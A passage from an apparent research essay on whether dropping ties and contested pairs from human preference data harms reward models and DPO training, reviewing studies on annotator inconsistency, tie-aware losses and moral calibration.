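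The increase to 300 is probably too large. Lee appears to treat half votes as varying as much as full votes, but a tie always contributes one half, so it adds no random variation. Allowing for that, about 235 votes would be enough, which is also roughly how many a developer would have to collect to get 186 with a winner. Deleting ties therefore does little harm when deciding which chatbot is better, as the old result on the sign test also implies. Lee is right that a tie carries no information about direction, but if tie rates nearly double when chatbots are closely matched, ties do carry information about the size of the difference.

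The formula also shows that a small panel of annotators can reveal little about how divided people are. Reliably distinguishing a pair that splits people 60–40 from one that splits them evenly takes about 263 labels, but the filters used in practice often rely on three to five. The five-annotator threshold keeps 42% of the 60–40 pairs and 38% of the even ones, so chance mostly determines which divided pairs reach the model.

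## Telling real disagreement from answers without an opinion

The best principled argument for discarding labels is that some of them are guesses by people who had no preference but were required to choose. Keeping those labels adds random noise to the training data without preserving the diversity of human values.

Answers from annotators without an opinion can greatly shrink the reward gap a model learns. Suppose 30% of annotators have a view on a pair, and 80% of those prefer response A, while the other 70% pick at random. A then gets 59% of the labels, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of 0.36. It would learn a gap of 1.39 if it were trained only on labels from the annotators with a view.

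This is an argument for removing certain answers or annotators, but not the pairs on which people disagree, because random labels often match by luck and people with firm views often disagree. A developer can't tell empty answers from real ones with only one label per person.

### Non-attitudes

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) argued that many people answer survey questions about politics without holding an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The evidence came from several interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A public in which 30% hold fixed views and 70% answer at random would produce that figure, because half of the people answering at random would give the same answer twice.

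The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and utilities. Converse thought that most people had never considered the issue before the interview and made "rather capricious constructions" of the question. Answers about school desegregation were steadier, and loyalty to a political party was steadier still. In his view, people have more settled views about familiar groups than about abstract arrangements.

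A third interview tested whether people who switched sides between the first two had a real attitude. If they had none, their second answer should not predict their third. The data fitted this almost perfectly on housing and utilities, and came close on the other questions. But people with a weak, steady lean would produce the same result. Someone who picks side A 77% of the time is as likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, so among people who have just switched, the latest answer doesn't help to predict the next. If everyone leaned this strongly, half to each side, 13 in 20 would again give matching answers. That figure could mean that most people have no opinion or that everyone has a mild one.

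According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), other political scientists strongly challenged Converse's conclusion. These critics agreed that people's answers fluctuate a great deal, but disputed that this shows people have no attitudes.

### Constructed preferences and different readings

People may also form a judgment only when someone asks for it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of research on this to AI training data. People who choose A over B may still give B the higher score on a numerical scale. They also choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. One explanation is that people have many considerations about a subject and answer from whichever come to mind.

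Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. It carries some information. An annotator who would choose A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. Training on it becomes a problem when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the two responses.

Annotators may also be answering different questions. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. They might agree completely if the developer asked about each quality separately. Asking the same question again won't expose the problem, because each annotator will give the same answer.

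Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types. Their examples, all from the PRISM dataset, are scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same response on different occasions.

| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference behind the answer | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
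| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 91 and 50 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and respect differences between people |

They propose four consistency tests to tell the types apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or compare a person's answers to different items about the same value. They take answers that change over time as a sign of non-attitudes and answers that change with the wording as a sign of constructed preferences.

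### Filtering by consistency

A consistency filter compares an annotator's answers to the same question over time, whereas an agreement filter compares answers from different annotators. Suppose one annotator in ten wants the dying father's treatment to continue, and says so every time. A majority label erases that vote, but a consistency filter keeps it. It would instead remove someone who sides with the majority once and against it when asked again. In principle, a developer could use it to remove answers without an opinion behind them and keep all the real disagreement.

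In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries, but none of the 4 involving contested values.

If that pattern holds, the labels that most deserve removal are those for greetings like "Hello", and the labels for moral questions contain something worth keeping. But the classification method partly guaranteed the pattern. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, which is easy to do for a greeting and hard for a moral question. They would probably have classified random answers to a moral question as constructed preferences. They also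 examined only inconsistent cases, so the 25 in 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. A changed score also doesn't always mean a changed preference. The person who scored the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to the alternative both times.

The second dataset was *PluriHarms* (2026), in which Americans rated how harmful prompts were instead of choosing the better of two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they thought differed only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

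The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about bank executives' education and 24% for the reactor prompts. But the average rating was 15 points lower for the second reactor prompt than for the first. Many annotators may therefore have seen a difference in meaning that the one researcher who judged which prompts were equivalent did not.

### Two figures that need adjusting

According to the *PluriHarms* abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points, but the paper's appendix supports smaller effects.

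The 13.2 points are the difference between the average rating of the more consistent half of annotators and that of the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To classify each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the annotators changed the classification of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts must be added to reach the published figure. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change the classification of some close prompts too, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

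The way the researchers measured inconsistency for these results is a more serious problem, because nobody answered the same question twice. They grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences.

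Suppose two annotators rate 20 prompts. Ten are harmless and ten concern weapons, with five of the weapons prompts grave and five borderline. The strict annotator rates all ten weapons prompts 100 and the rest 0. The permissive one rates the five grave prompts 100 and the rest 0. Each would give the same ratings again next week, yet the strict annotator's ratio is 0 and the permissive one's is about 1.4. A filter based on this ratio would remove the permissive annotator for having different standards.

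In the real data, people with higher ratios did rate prompts as less harmful (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments lean toward permissiveness. The correlation could also arise partly because the ratio counts permissive views as unstable. Their filter may therefore discard some of the disagreement that a consistency test is meant to protect. They say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

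### People who change their answer to a moral question

Better evidence on moral choices comes from asking people the same question more than once. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 404 people who chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and positions of the patients so that people wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

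When people faced the same choice again days later, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. Guessing would have produced a much higher rate, so most of these answers reflected real opinions. Converse's interval was two years, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

People were less consistent when a choice involved more trade-offs, and when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally. A filter that drops inconsistent answers would therefore remove more of the hard moral choices than the easy ones, which is also the complaint against agreement filters.

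Inconsistency doesn't always come from carelessness, either. Some participants took fewer factors into account as the sessions went on, while others varied in ways that looked random. Those who simplified may have been working out what they thought or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues say that an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, depending on whether the change was arbitrary or reflected new values. The choices alone don't show which it was.

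### Three worlds behind one vote

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out mathematically what a developer can learn from different ways of asking. They score an answer +1 if it favors A, −1 if it favors B, and 0 if it is a tie, a refusal or any other failure to choose. Each person has a stable tendency, m, which is their chance of answering A minus their chance of answering B. Someone who picks A nine times in ten and B otherwise has an m of 0.8. Three quantities then describe a pair:

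- *Average preference* (μ) is the average of m across people.
- *Persistent disagreement* (τ) is the variance of m across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency, and 1 if half the people always choose A and half always choose B.
- *Non-binary mass* (α) is the average chance of an answer of 0.

Now suppose the developer forces a choice, collects one anonymous vote per person, and people with no preference toss a fair coin. The share of votes for A is (1 + μ) / 2. Since neither τ nor α appears in this formula, collecting more votes improves the estimate of μ and reveals nothing about the other two. A 50–50 vote, for instance, fits three very different worlds:

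| World | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the noise in the first world, giving different people different answers in the second, and asking for more information or abstaining in the third. They prove that no test based only on anonymous forced choices can tell two such worlds apart better than chance. Agreement filters can't tell them apart either, because they would keep the same share of pairs in all three worlds.

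The more one-sided a vote is, the less ambiguous it is. If μ is the difference between the two vote shares, the share of people without a preference, α, is at most 1 − abs(μ), and persistent disagreement, τ, is at most 1 − α − μ². With a 60–40 vote, persistent disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and up to 80% of people could have no preference. With a 95–5 vote, persistent disagreement is at most 0.19, and at most 10% of people have no preference. Votes are therefore hardest to interpret on close pairs, which filters tend to remove.

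Undecided people may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. In the kidney experiment, people who would have chosen the coin flip seemed to lean toward the patient the majority favored when they had to pick one. If the undecided can lean either way, forced choice doesn't even reveal the average preference. A 60% vote for A could come from 30% who prefer A, 40% who prefer B, and 30% who are undecided but all pick A when they have to choose.

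### Comparing people with themselves

If people can abstain, the developer can measure the non-binary mass by counting how many do. This identifies the third world, but the first two still look the same. Asking the same people twice identifies the second world but can't separate the first from the third, so a developer needs both methods to distinguish all three.

Repeated questions work because people with firm views give the same answer again. If a developer multiplies a person's two answers, the product is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. For a person with tendency m, the average product is m², provided that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. The average across people is μ² + τ, and since the votes already give μ, subtracting μ² leaves τ. Saravanan and colleagues also express this in terms of disagreement:

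disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ / 2

When a vote splits 60–40, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If people who answer again contradict themselves 18% of the time, the difference is 30 percentage points, so τ is 0.60. Of the 48 points of disagreement, 30 then come from lasting differences between people and 18 from individuals changing their answers.

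These numbers could come, for example, from a population where 62.5% of people choose A nine times in ten and 37.5% choose B nine times in ten. If people had instead contradicted themselves 48% of the time, τ would be zero, and the 60–40 vote would mean only that everyone leans slightly toward A.

The same calculation works for Converse's survey. On an evenly split issue, two randomly chosen people would disagree 50% of the time, and people contradicted their own earlier answers about 35% of the time, so τ is 0.30. It would be the same whether 30% of people had firm views and the rest guessed, or everyone had a mild lean. Telling these cases apart would take at least four answers from each person. It would also take a large study, because all four answers would match for 39% of people in the first case and 36% in the second.

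Annotators can disagree persistently for reasons other than values, such as a lasting taste for headings or a habit of reading "helpful" as "brief". Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the non-binary mass combines ties, refusals and incomparability unless annotators have a separate button for each.

### What it would cost

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels would be enough to choose the right treatment for every question at once. The developer sets a threshold for τ and another for α. The margin, Γ, is the smallest distance between any question's true value and the threshold. For Q questions and an error probability of δ, a sufficient number of repeat pairs per question is:

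n = (32 / Γ²) × ln(6Q / δ)

A repeat pair is two answers from the same person. With 1,000 questions, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of any error, the formula gives about 37,400 repeat pairs per question, or 37 million in all. Each question would also need about 149,700 anonymous votes and 2,340 answers with an option to abstain, and no ordinary annotation project could afford to collect this much data.

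These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer labels may be enough in practice. In simulations with 360 questions, the method reliably recovered the three treatments using 512 anonymous votes per question, plus at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 answers that allowed abstention. With 64 repeat pairs, however, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so roughly one in seven of the simulated questions with little persistent disagreement would still appear to have a lot. Collecting 512 votes per question would also require about a hundred times as many as many preference datasets have.

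The simulations used synthetic data that followed the theory's assumptions, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that people behave this way. The assumption that a second answer doesn't depend on the first is especially doubtful, because people may remember what they said. Suppose everyone is equally likely to answer A or B, but when asked again, they recall their first answer and repeat it 60% of the time. They would contradict themselves only 20% of the time, and τ would be estimated at 0.6 when its true value is zero.

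Longer gaps between repeated questions make people less likely to remember their earlier answers but give them more time to change their minds. The kidney researchers tried to limit both problems by shuffling the material and spacing the sessions over days. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier pair of kidney studies with 30 and 82 people, spread up to ten sessions over two weeks.

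Measuring persistent disagreement for a whole category of prompts takes far fewer annotations than measuring it for each prompt. A developer could take 1,000 moral prompts and, for each one, collect two answers from one annotator and one answer each from two others. The average difference between how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves would then be accurate to about 4 percentage points. This would show how much of the disagreement over moral prompts persists, but not which individual prompts divide people.

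Checking individual annotators is affordable too. In Ghafouri and colleagues' cheapest plan, 5% to 8% of each annotator's items are repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. At the lower rate, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Over 20 repeated two-way choices, someone who picks at random would contradict themselves about ten times on average, and would have only a 2% chance of doing so five times or fewer.

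Such a check identifies people who guess at everything, but many people may guess only on some subjects. In *PluriHarms*, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes than between annotators. Someone who gives "Hello" inconsistent scores may still have firm views on assisted dying, so a developer would need to repeat moral prompts before discarding anyone's moral judgments.

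## Experiments that keep or drop the uncertain pairs

The calculations in earlier sections predict how dropping ties or low-agreement pairs changes a reward gap. Training one model with those pairs and another without them tests the effect more directly. The published results seem to conflict. In some experiments, models give better answers once the researchers remove close or conflicting pairs. In others, removing them makes a model overconfident or weakens the effect of training. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an uncertain pair, how they trained on it and what they tested afterwards.

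### Removing pairs with small reward gaps

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. They ranked the pairs by how far apart the model scored the two responses, regardless of which scored higher. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs and used each one to train a language model by reinforcement learning. On 512 prompts, GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the responses annotators had preferred. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

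| Model | All pairs | Random subset | Large gaps only | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Filtering raised the win rate by 5 to 11 points over training on all the pairs. The true gains are probably somewhat smaller, because each filtered result is the best of several subset sizes, chosen on the same test. Removing 40% of the pairs at random also raised Mistral's win rate by 4.5 points, so results can vary by several points regardless of which pairs are removed. Still, filtered data beat both the full data and the randomly reduced data for every model.

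The removed pairs had unreliable labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the dataset's label less than half of the time among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% among the fifth with the largest. One likely reason is that the first reward model had trained on the same labels. When a label contradicts the pattern in other pairs, their effects on the model partly cancel out, leaving a small gap. If so, the filter removes labels that go against the general pattern, including minority views as well as mistakes.

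Lin and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the filter. Most pairs have a single label, which the loss treats as certain even if only 60% of people would agree with it. The error is smaller when nearly everyone agrees, so they recommend pairs with large gaps. But they assume in their formula that the label always names the response most people prefer. If labels are random draws from the public, 40% of the labels on pairs with a 60% majority favor the other response, and the loss is right on average.

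The remaining argument is that a single label on a close pair is noisy. Collecting more labels would also solve that problem, but Lin and colleagues reject this as too expensive because estimating the split on a close pair to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required.

The filtered reward models also became more confident. The average probability they gave to the annotators' choice rose as the filter removed more pairs, while the share of test pairs they got right hardly changed. Lin and colleagues call this probability "calibrated accuracy" and count the rise as an improvement, but higher confidence alone doesn't show better calibration.

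The filter worked best when it kept 50% to 60% of the data. Performance tended to fall when it kept less, which the researchers attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

### Removing conflicts and doubtful labels

A pair can also be uncertain because one response is better by one standard and worse by another. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this with UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Nearly 30% of the pairs contained an explicit conflict between these ratings.

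The researchers labeled each pair on one quality only and trained a small reward model for each quality. They used the models for the other qualities to check each label, and kept the 30% of pairs whose labels those models agreed with most strongly. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the trained model won 21.0% of comparisons. It won 15.2% after training on all the pairs and 14.7% after training on a random 30%. When the researchers kept the pairs with the most conflict instead, the model became worse than it had been before training.

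Conflicting pairs did harm in ordinary DPO. Besides deleting them, Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduced the harm with a loss that keeps every pair but gives the conflicting ones less influence. The resulting model had a 19.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and matched the filtered model in a second set of comparisons. But its advantage shrank as the researchers added conflicts. At the highest level of conflict, its win rate was 15.4%, compared with 20.4% for the filtered model.

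Filtering for pairs in which the same answer is better on each quality relies on the assumption that conflicts between qualities come mainly from poor data and not from real trade-offs. This is reasonable if a rater has misjudged a fact. It is less reasonable if a user asks whether to tell a friend a painful truth, because one answer may be more honest and the other kinder, however carefully people rate them. The filter favors pairs in which the same answer is both more honest and kinder, and a model can't learn from those how to weigh honesty against kindness.

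Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The best method deleted a pair if most of six other reward models gave a higher score to the response that the dataset marked as worse.

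| Dataset | Average score, original data | Average score after deletion by vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 6.00 | 7.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 |

No other method raised the score on all four datasets. Across the 52 combinations of method and dataset, cleaning raised the score in 22 and lowered it in 30. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the cleaned model at least as good as the original. This measure counts ties as successes, so a model could get well over 50% without being any better. Nearly every method did well on this measure.

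The effect also depended on the type of data. With four other base models, deleting pairs by vote again raised every score on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, both of which include judgments of safety. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it lowered the score in five of eight cases. Yeh and Li observe that their voting method tends to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful, which are common in Anthropic's data. Much of the gain may therefore come from deleting arbitrary labels rather than moral disagreement.

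They also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. This explains why deleting pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels, since a reversed label on a greeting is no more meaningful than the original. It also fits the finding that most dropped pairs have little to do with values, although 50 pairs from a dataset with few sensitive prompts aren't enough to confirm it.

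Yeh and Li acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which labels are wrong. They judge the cleaning by its results, as measured by a reward model. If that model has the same biases as the six reward models that selected the data, the method will look better than it is.

### Putting ties back into DPO

Chen and colleagues trained models on clear pairs alone and on clear pairs plus tied pairs that they constructed themselves. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality, scored them against a reference translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English, and 800 for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, they started from human comparisons and treated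 the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as tied. These ties made up 15% of the pairs.

Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so for tied pairs the researchers treated the translation with the slightly higher score, or the summary a person had chosen, as the winner. They also trained models with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson losses, which account for ties. They repeated the training with different values of β; higher values keep the model closer to its starting point. The table shows the best result for each method, excluding one run whose translations were three times too long.

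| Task | Before training | DPO, clear pairs | DPO, clear and tied pairs | Rao-Kupper loss, both | Davidson loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, BLEURT score | 61.6 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| French to English, BLEURT score | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Summaries, share judged better than a human's | 37.5% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 71.5% |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best result on all three tasks. The drop is clearer at a fixed β of 0.1, where adding ties reduced the share of winning summaries from 62.5% to 57.4%. At the same β, the share was 67.6% with the Rao-Kupper loss and 71.5% with the Davidson loss.

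The tie-aware losses also changed the model less, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if a model behaves exactly as it did before training. On Chinese, ordinary DPO with clear pairs reached its best score at a divergence of 29, while the Rao-Kupper loss reached the same score at 12 and the Davidson loss at 13. This matters because the models that moved furthest from the starting model tended to produce long, repetitive translations that BLEURT wrongly scored as good.

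The tie-aware losses did less well on French than they appear to in the table. On BLEU and COMET, two other measures of translation quality, they scored slightly worse than ordinary DPO, with or without the ties. Small differences in this study may also be due to chance, because Chen and colleagues used a single random seed throughout and tested only 256 summaries. A gap of two or three points between summary models therefore means little.

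Ordinary DPO gained nothing from the tied pairs, probably because it was trying to fit arbitrary choices. The labels on those pairs seem to have carried almost no useful information. When the researchers reversed the winner in every tied pair of summaries, the model's win rate went from 58.6% to 60.9%. Models trained with the tie-aware losses on the same data, with the same β, reached 68% and 69%.

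### How a model trained on clear pairs treats a tie

The argument's second premise would fail if a model could learn from clear pairs alone that similar responses deserve similar scores. Chen and colleagues tested this using 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations, which they made from new Chinese sentences.

A model trained with DPO on clear pairs gave most of the tied pairs, which were nearly equal translations, a probability near 0 or 1. With a β of 0.1, its reward gaps on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13, and a gap of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to one. The gaps averaged 0.7, so the model favored the higher-scoring translation only slightly overall.

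The researchers also used the gaps to classify each pair as a win or a tie, whichever was more probable under the Rao-Kupper model. With their tie parameter, any pair with a gap below 0.85 counted as a tie.

| Training, with β = 0.1 | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
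| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

About three quarters of the improvement on ties came from simply including them in training, even with the ordinary loss and nearly arbitrary winners. The rest came from the Rao-Kupper loss. A developer who can't change the loss could therefore make a model less overconfident by keeping close pairs, though quality would drop somewhat.

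These results support the second premise, but the training data were extreme. The clear pairs contrasted the best of 32 translations with the worst, as some developers do when they select pairs by reward gap. A filter that removes only the closest tenth of pairs leaves many moderately close ones, so it would probably cause less overconfidence. BLEURT may also give two translations equal scores when a reader would clearly prefer one. But the training labels also came from BLEURT, so the model failed by the same standard it was trained on.

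### Five ways to treat disagreement

Chen and colleagues studied pairs that are close in quality, while Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, studied disagreement between people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Each response got about three ratings on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. On each quality, raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses.

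The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into DPO training data in five ways and trained seven language models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much data was available under each method. The figure for unanimous ratings is estimated from the rate of disagreement.

| Treatment of disagreement | Average fall in toxicity | Labels available |
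|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Take one person's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 | About 260 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity six times as much as requiring consensus. But the consensus method had only 260 labels, about 5% as many as the method that kept everything, and a model may learn little from so few labels however researchers choose them. The study doesn't include a random sample of the same size, which would have separated the effect of removing disagreement from the effect of having less data.

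The three methods that give each response a single label allow a fairer comparison. Averaging, which can still reflect one person's strong dissent, reduced toxicity 45% more than majority voting did. Keeping every rating provided three times as many labels as averaging but did only slightly better, so the amount of data doesn't seem to explain everything. The comparison is still imperfect because DPO needs one response to be rated higher than the other, so the methods may have produced different numbers of usable pairs. Ali and colleagues don't report these numbers.

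They also tried simplifying the scale. Toxicity fell by 0.225 when they merged the five points into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and by 0.198 when they then dropped the neutral ratings. This is weak evidence that neutral answers help, because the difference was only marginally significant and dropping them also made the dataset smaller.

Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings gave slightly less toxic answers than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Discarding the comparisons people disagree on would therefore remove some real differences in outlook.

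However, a lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model represents those differences. GPT-4o-mini applies a single definition of toxicity, and the test always treats less toxicity as better. Keeping all the ratings moved the models further in a direction the researchers had chosen in advance, but the study didn't test whether it also taught them which responses people disagree about.

### Using ties to remove irrelevant preferences

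In 2026, researchers proposed tie training, which uses ties without requiring a new loss function. A developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in ways that shouldn't matter, and picks the winner of each pair at random. A model that favors an irrelevant feature will then be wrong half the time on these pairs. Log loss penalizes a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success, so training weakens the preference for that feature.

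The researchers tested this by having Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, recommend one of two hotels. Each hotel's true value depended on its price, location, star rating and amenities. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number followed that value almost perfectly. They then tested the model on data where this pattern held, was absent or was reversed. In the last two rows of the table, ties made up 30% of the training data or were added at a similar rate.

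| Training data | Same pattern | No pattern | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Clear pairs, plus ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Clear pairs, plus ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties made no difference to the results in the first column. They helped only when conditions changed, which may help explain why Chen and colleagues found that adding ties to ordinary DPO lowered quality. Their test material closely resembled their training material, so a model that relied on superficial signs would have performed almost as well.

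Tie training requires the developer to know that two responses are equally good. In the hotel experiment, a formula guaranteed this, but an annotator's tie does not. If someone is torn between an honest answer and a kind one, the answers differ in features that matter. Training their scores to be equal could teach the model a sensible way to weigh honesty against kindness. But if many pairs would still be judged ties after one answer became slightly more honest or slightly kinder, the model could learn to give both qualities less weight.

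### Why the results differ

The experiments use "uncertain" in different senses, and AI models or automatic measures make most of the judgments.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Sign of an uncertain pair | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | People | A small reward gap | GPT-4 |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Mainly an AI model | Conflict between qualities | AI judges |
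| Yeh and Li | People and AI models | Mainly doubts raised by AI models | GPT-4o and a reward model |
| Chen and colleagues | BLEURT for translations, people for summaries | Close scores | Automatic measures and a reward model |
| Ali and colleagues | People | Different ratings from different people | GPT-4o-mini |
| Tie training | A formula | Nearly equal value | The same formula |

Only Ali and colleagues used observed disagreement between people, and none of the experiments used ties that people had declared. In 2024, Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset with such ties. MultiPref now records them, so researchers could repeat the experiment with human judgments. The results might differ, because people sometimes call two answers to a moral question a tie even when the answers aren't close in quality.

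The choice of loss explains part of the conflict. Most of the evidence for filtering comes from training that requires a winner for every pair. A close pair with one label then adds mostly noise, so removing it helps. These experiments compare deleting an uncertain pair with treating it as if it had a clear winner, so they don't show that deletion is better than recording the tie or the split between annotators. When researchers tried an alternative, such as a tie-aware loss or a lower weight for conflicting pairs, it often gave most or all of the benefit of filtering.

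The share of ties in the test matters at least as much. In Chen and colleagues' classification test, the model trained on clear pairs did better than the tie-aware Rao-Kupper model on clear pairs and much worse on ties. It therefore has the higher overall accuracy if ties make up less than about 25% of the test, and the Rao-Kupper model does if they make up more. A test with no ties will favor filtering, no matter how overconfident the filtered model is about close cases.

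Most of the tests in these experiments score a model on agreed goals, namely better translations, more helpful answers or less toxicity. None compares a model's confidence on a moral question with the share of people who hold each view.

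## Whether models know which moral questions are contested

The third premise of the argument is that dropping uncertain pairs leaves models miscalibrated about moral ambiguity. Testing this requires comparing a model's answers to moral questions with people's answers. Several researchers have done so since 2025, mostly with finished models. They find that models are far more decisive than people on divisive questions, but they can't show that dropped pairs are the reason.

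### Calibration without an answer key

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. No later event settles whether a family should stop a dying father's treatment, so calibration on moral questions needs a different standard, and there are at least three candidates.

A model can be calibrated to the spread of human judgments. If 60% of people would choose answer A, such a model predicts 60%, or gives answer A in 60% of its replies. Researchers can measure the spread with a survey.

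Another standard is the uncertainty that the arguments warrant. A model meets this standard if it is confident when the reasons clearly favor one side and doubtful when they don't, whatever the public thinks. Surveys can't measure this directly, because the public's view may be mistaken.

The last standard is people's own willingness to choose. A model meets it by declining to pick a side in cases where people would also decline.

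A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, if the public splits 60–40 on a question, a model that picks its answer at random with those odds matches the spread of judgments, but each of its answers may sound completely certain.

Good calibration on average also doesn't show that a model can identify contested questions. If half of the pairs in a test split people 95–5 and half split them 55–45, a model that always predicts 75% for the more popular response is calibrated, because those responses get 75% of all the votes. But its predictions don't distinguish the two kinds of pair.

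### What log loss rewards

If a share p of the labels on a pair favor response A, and a model predicts a share q, the average log loss is:

L(q) = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)
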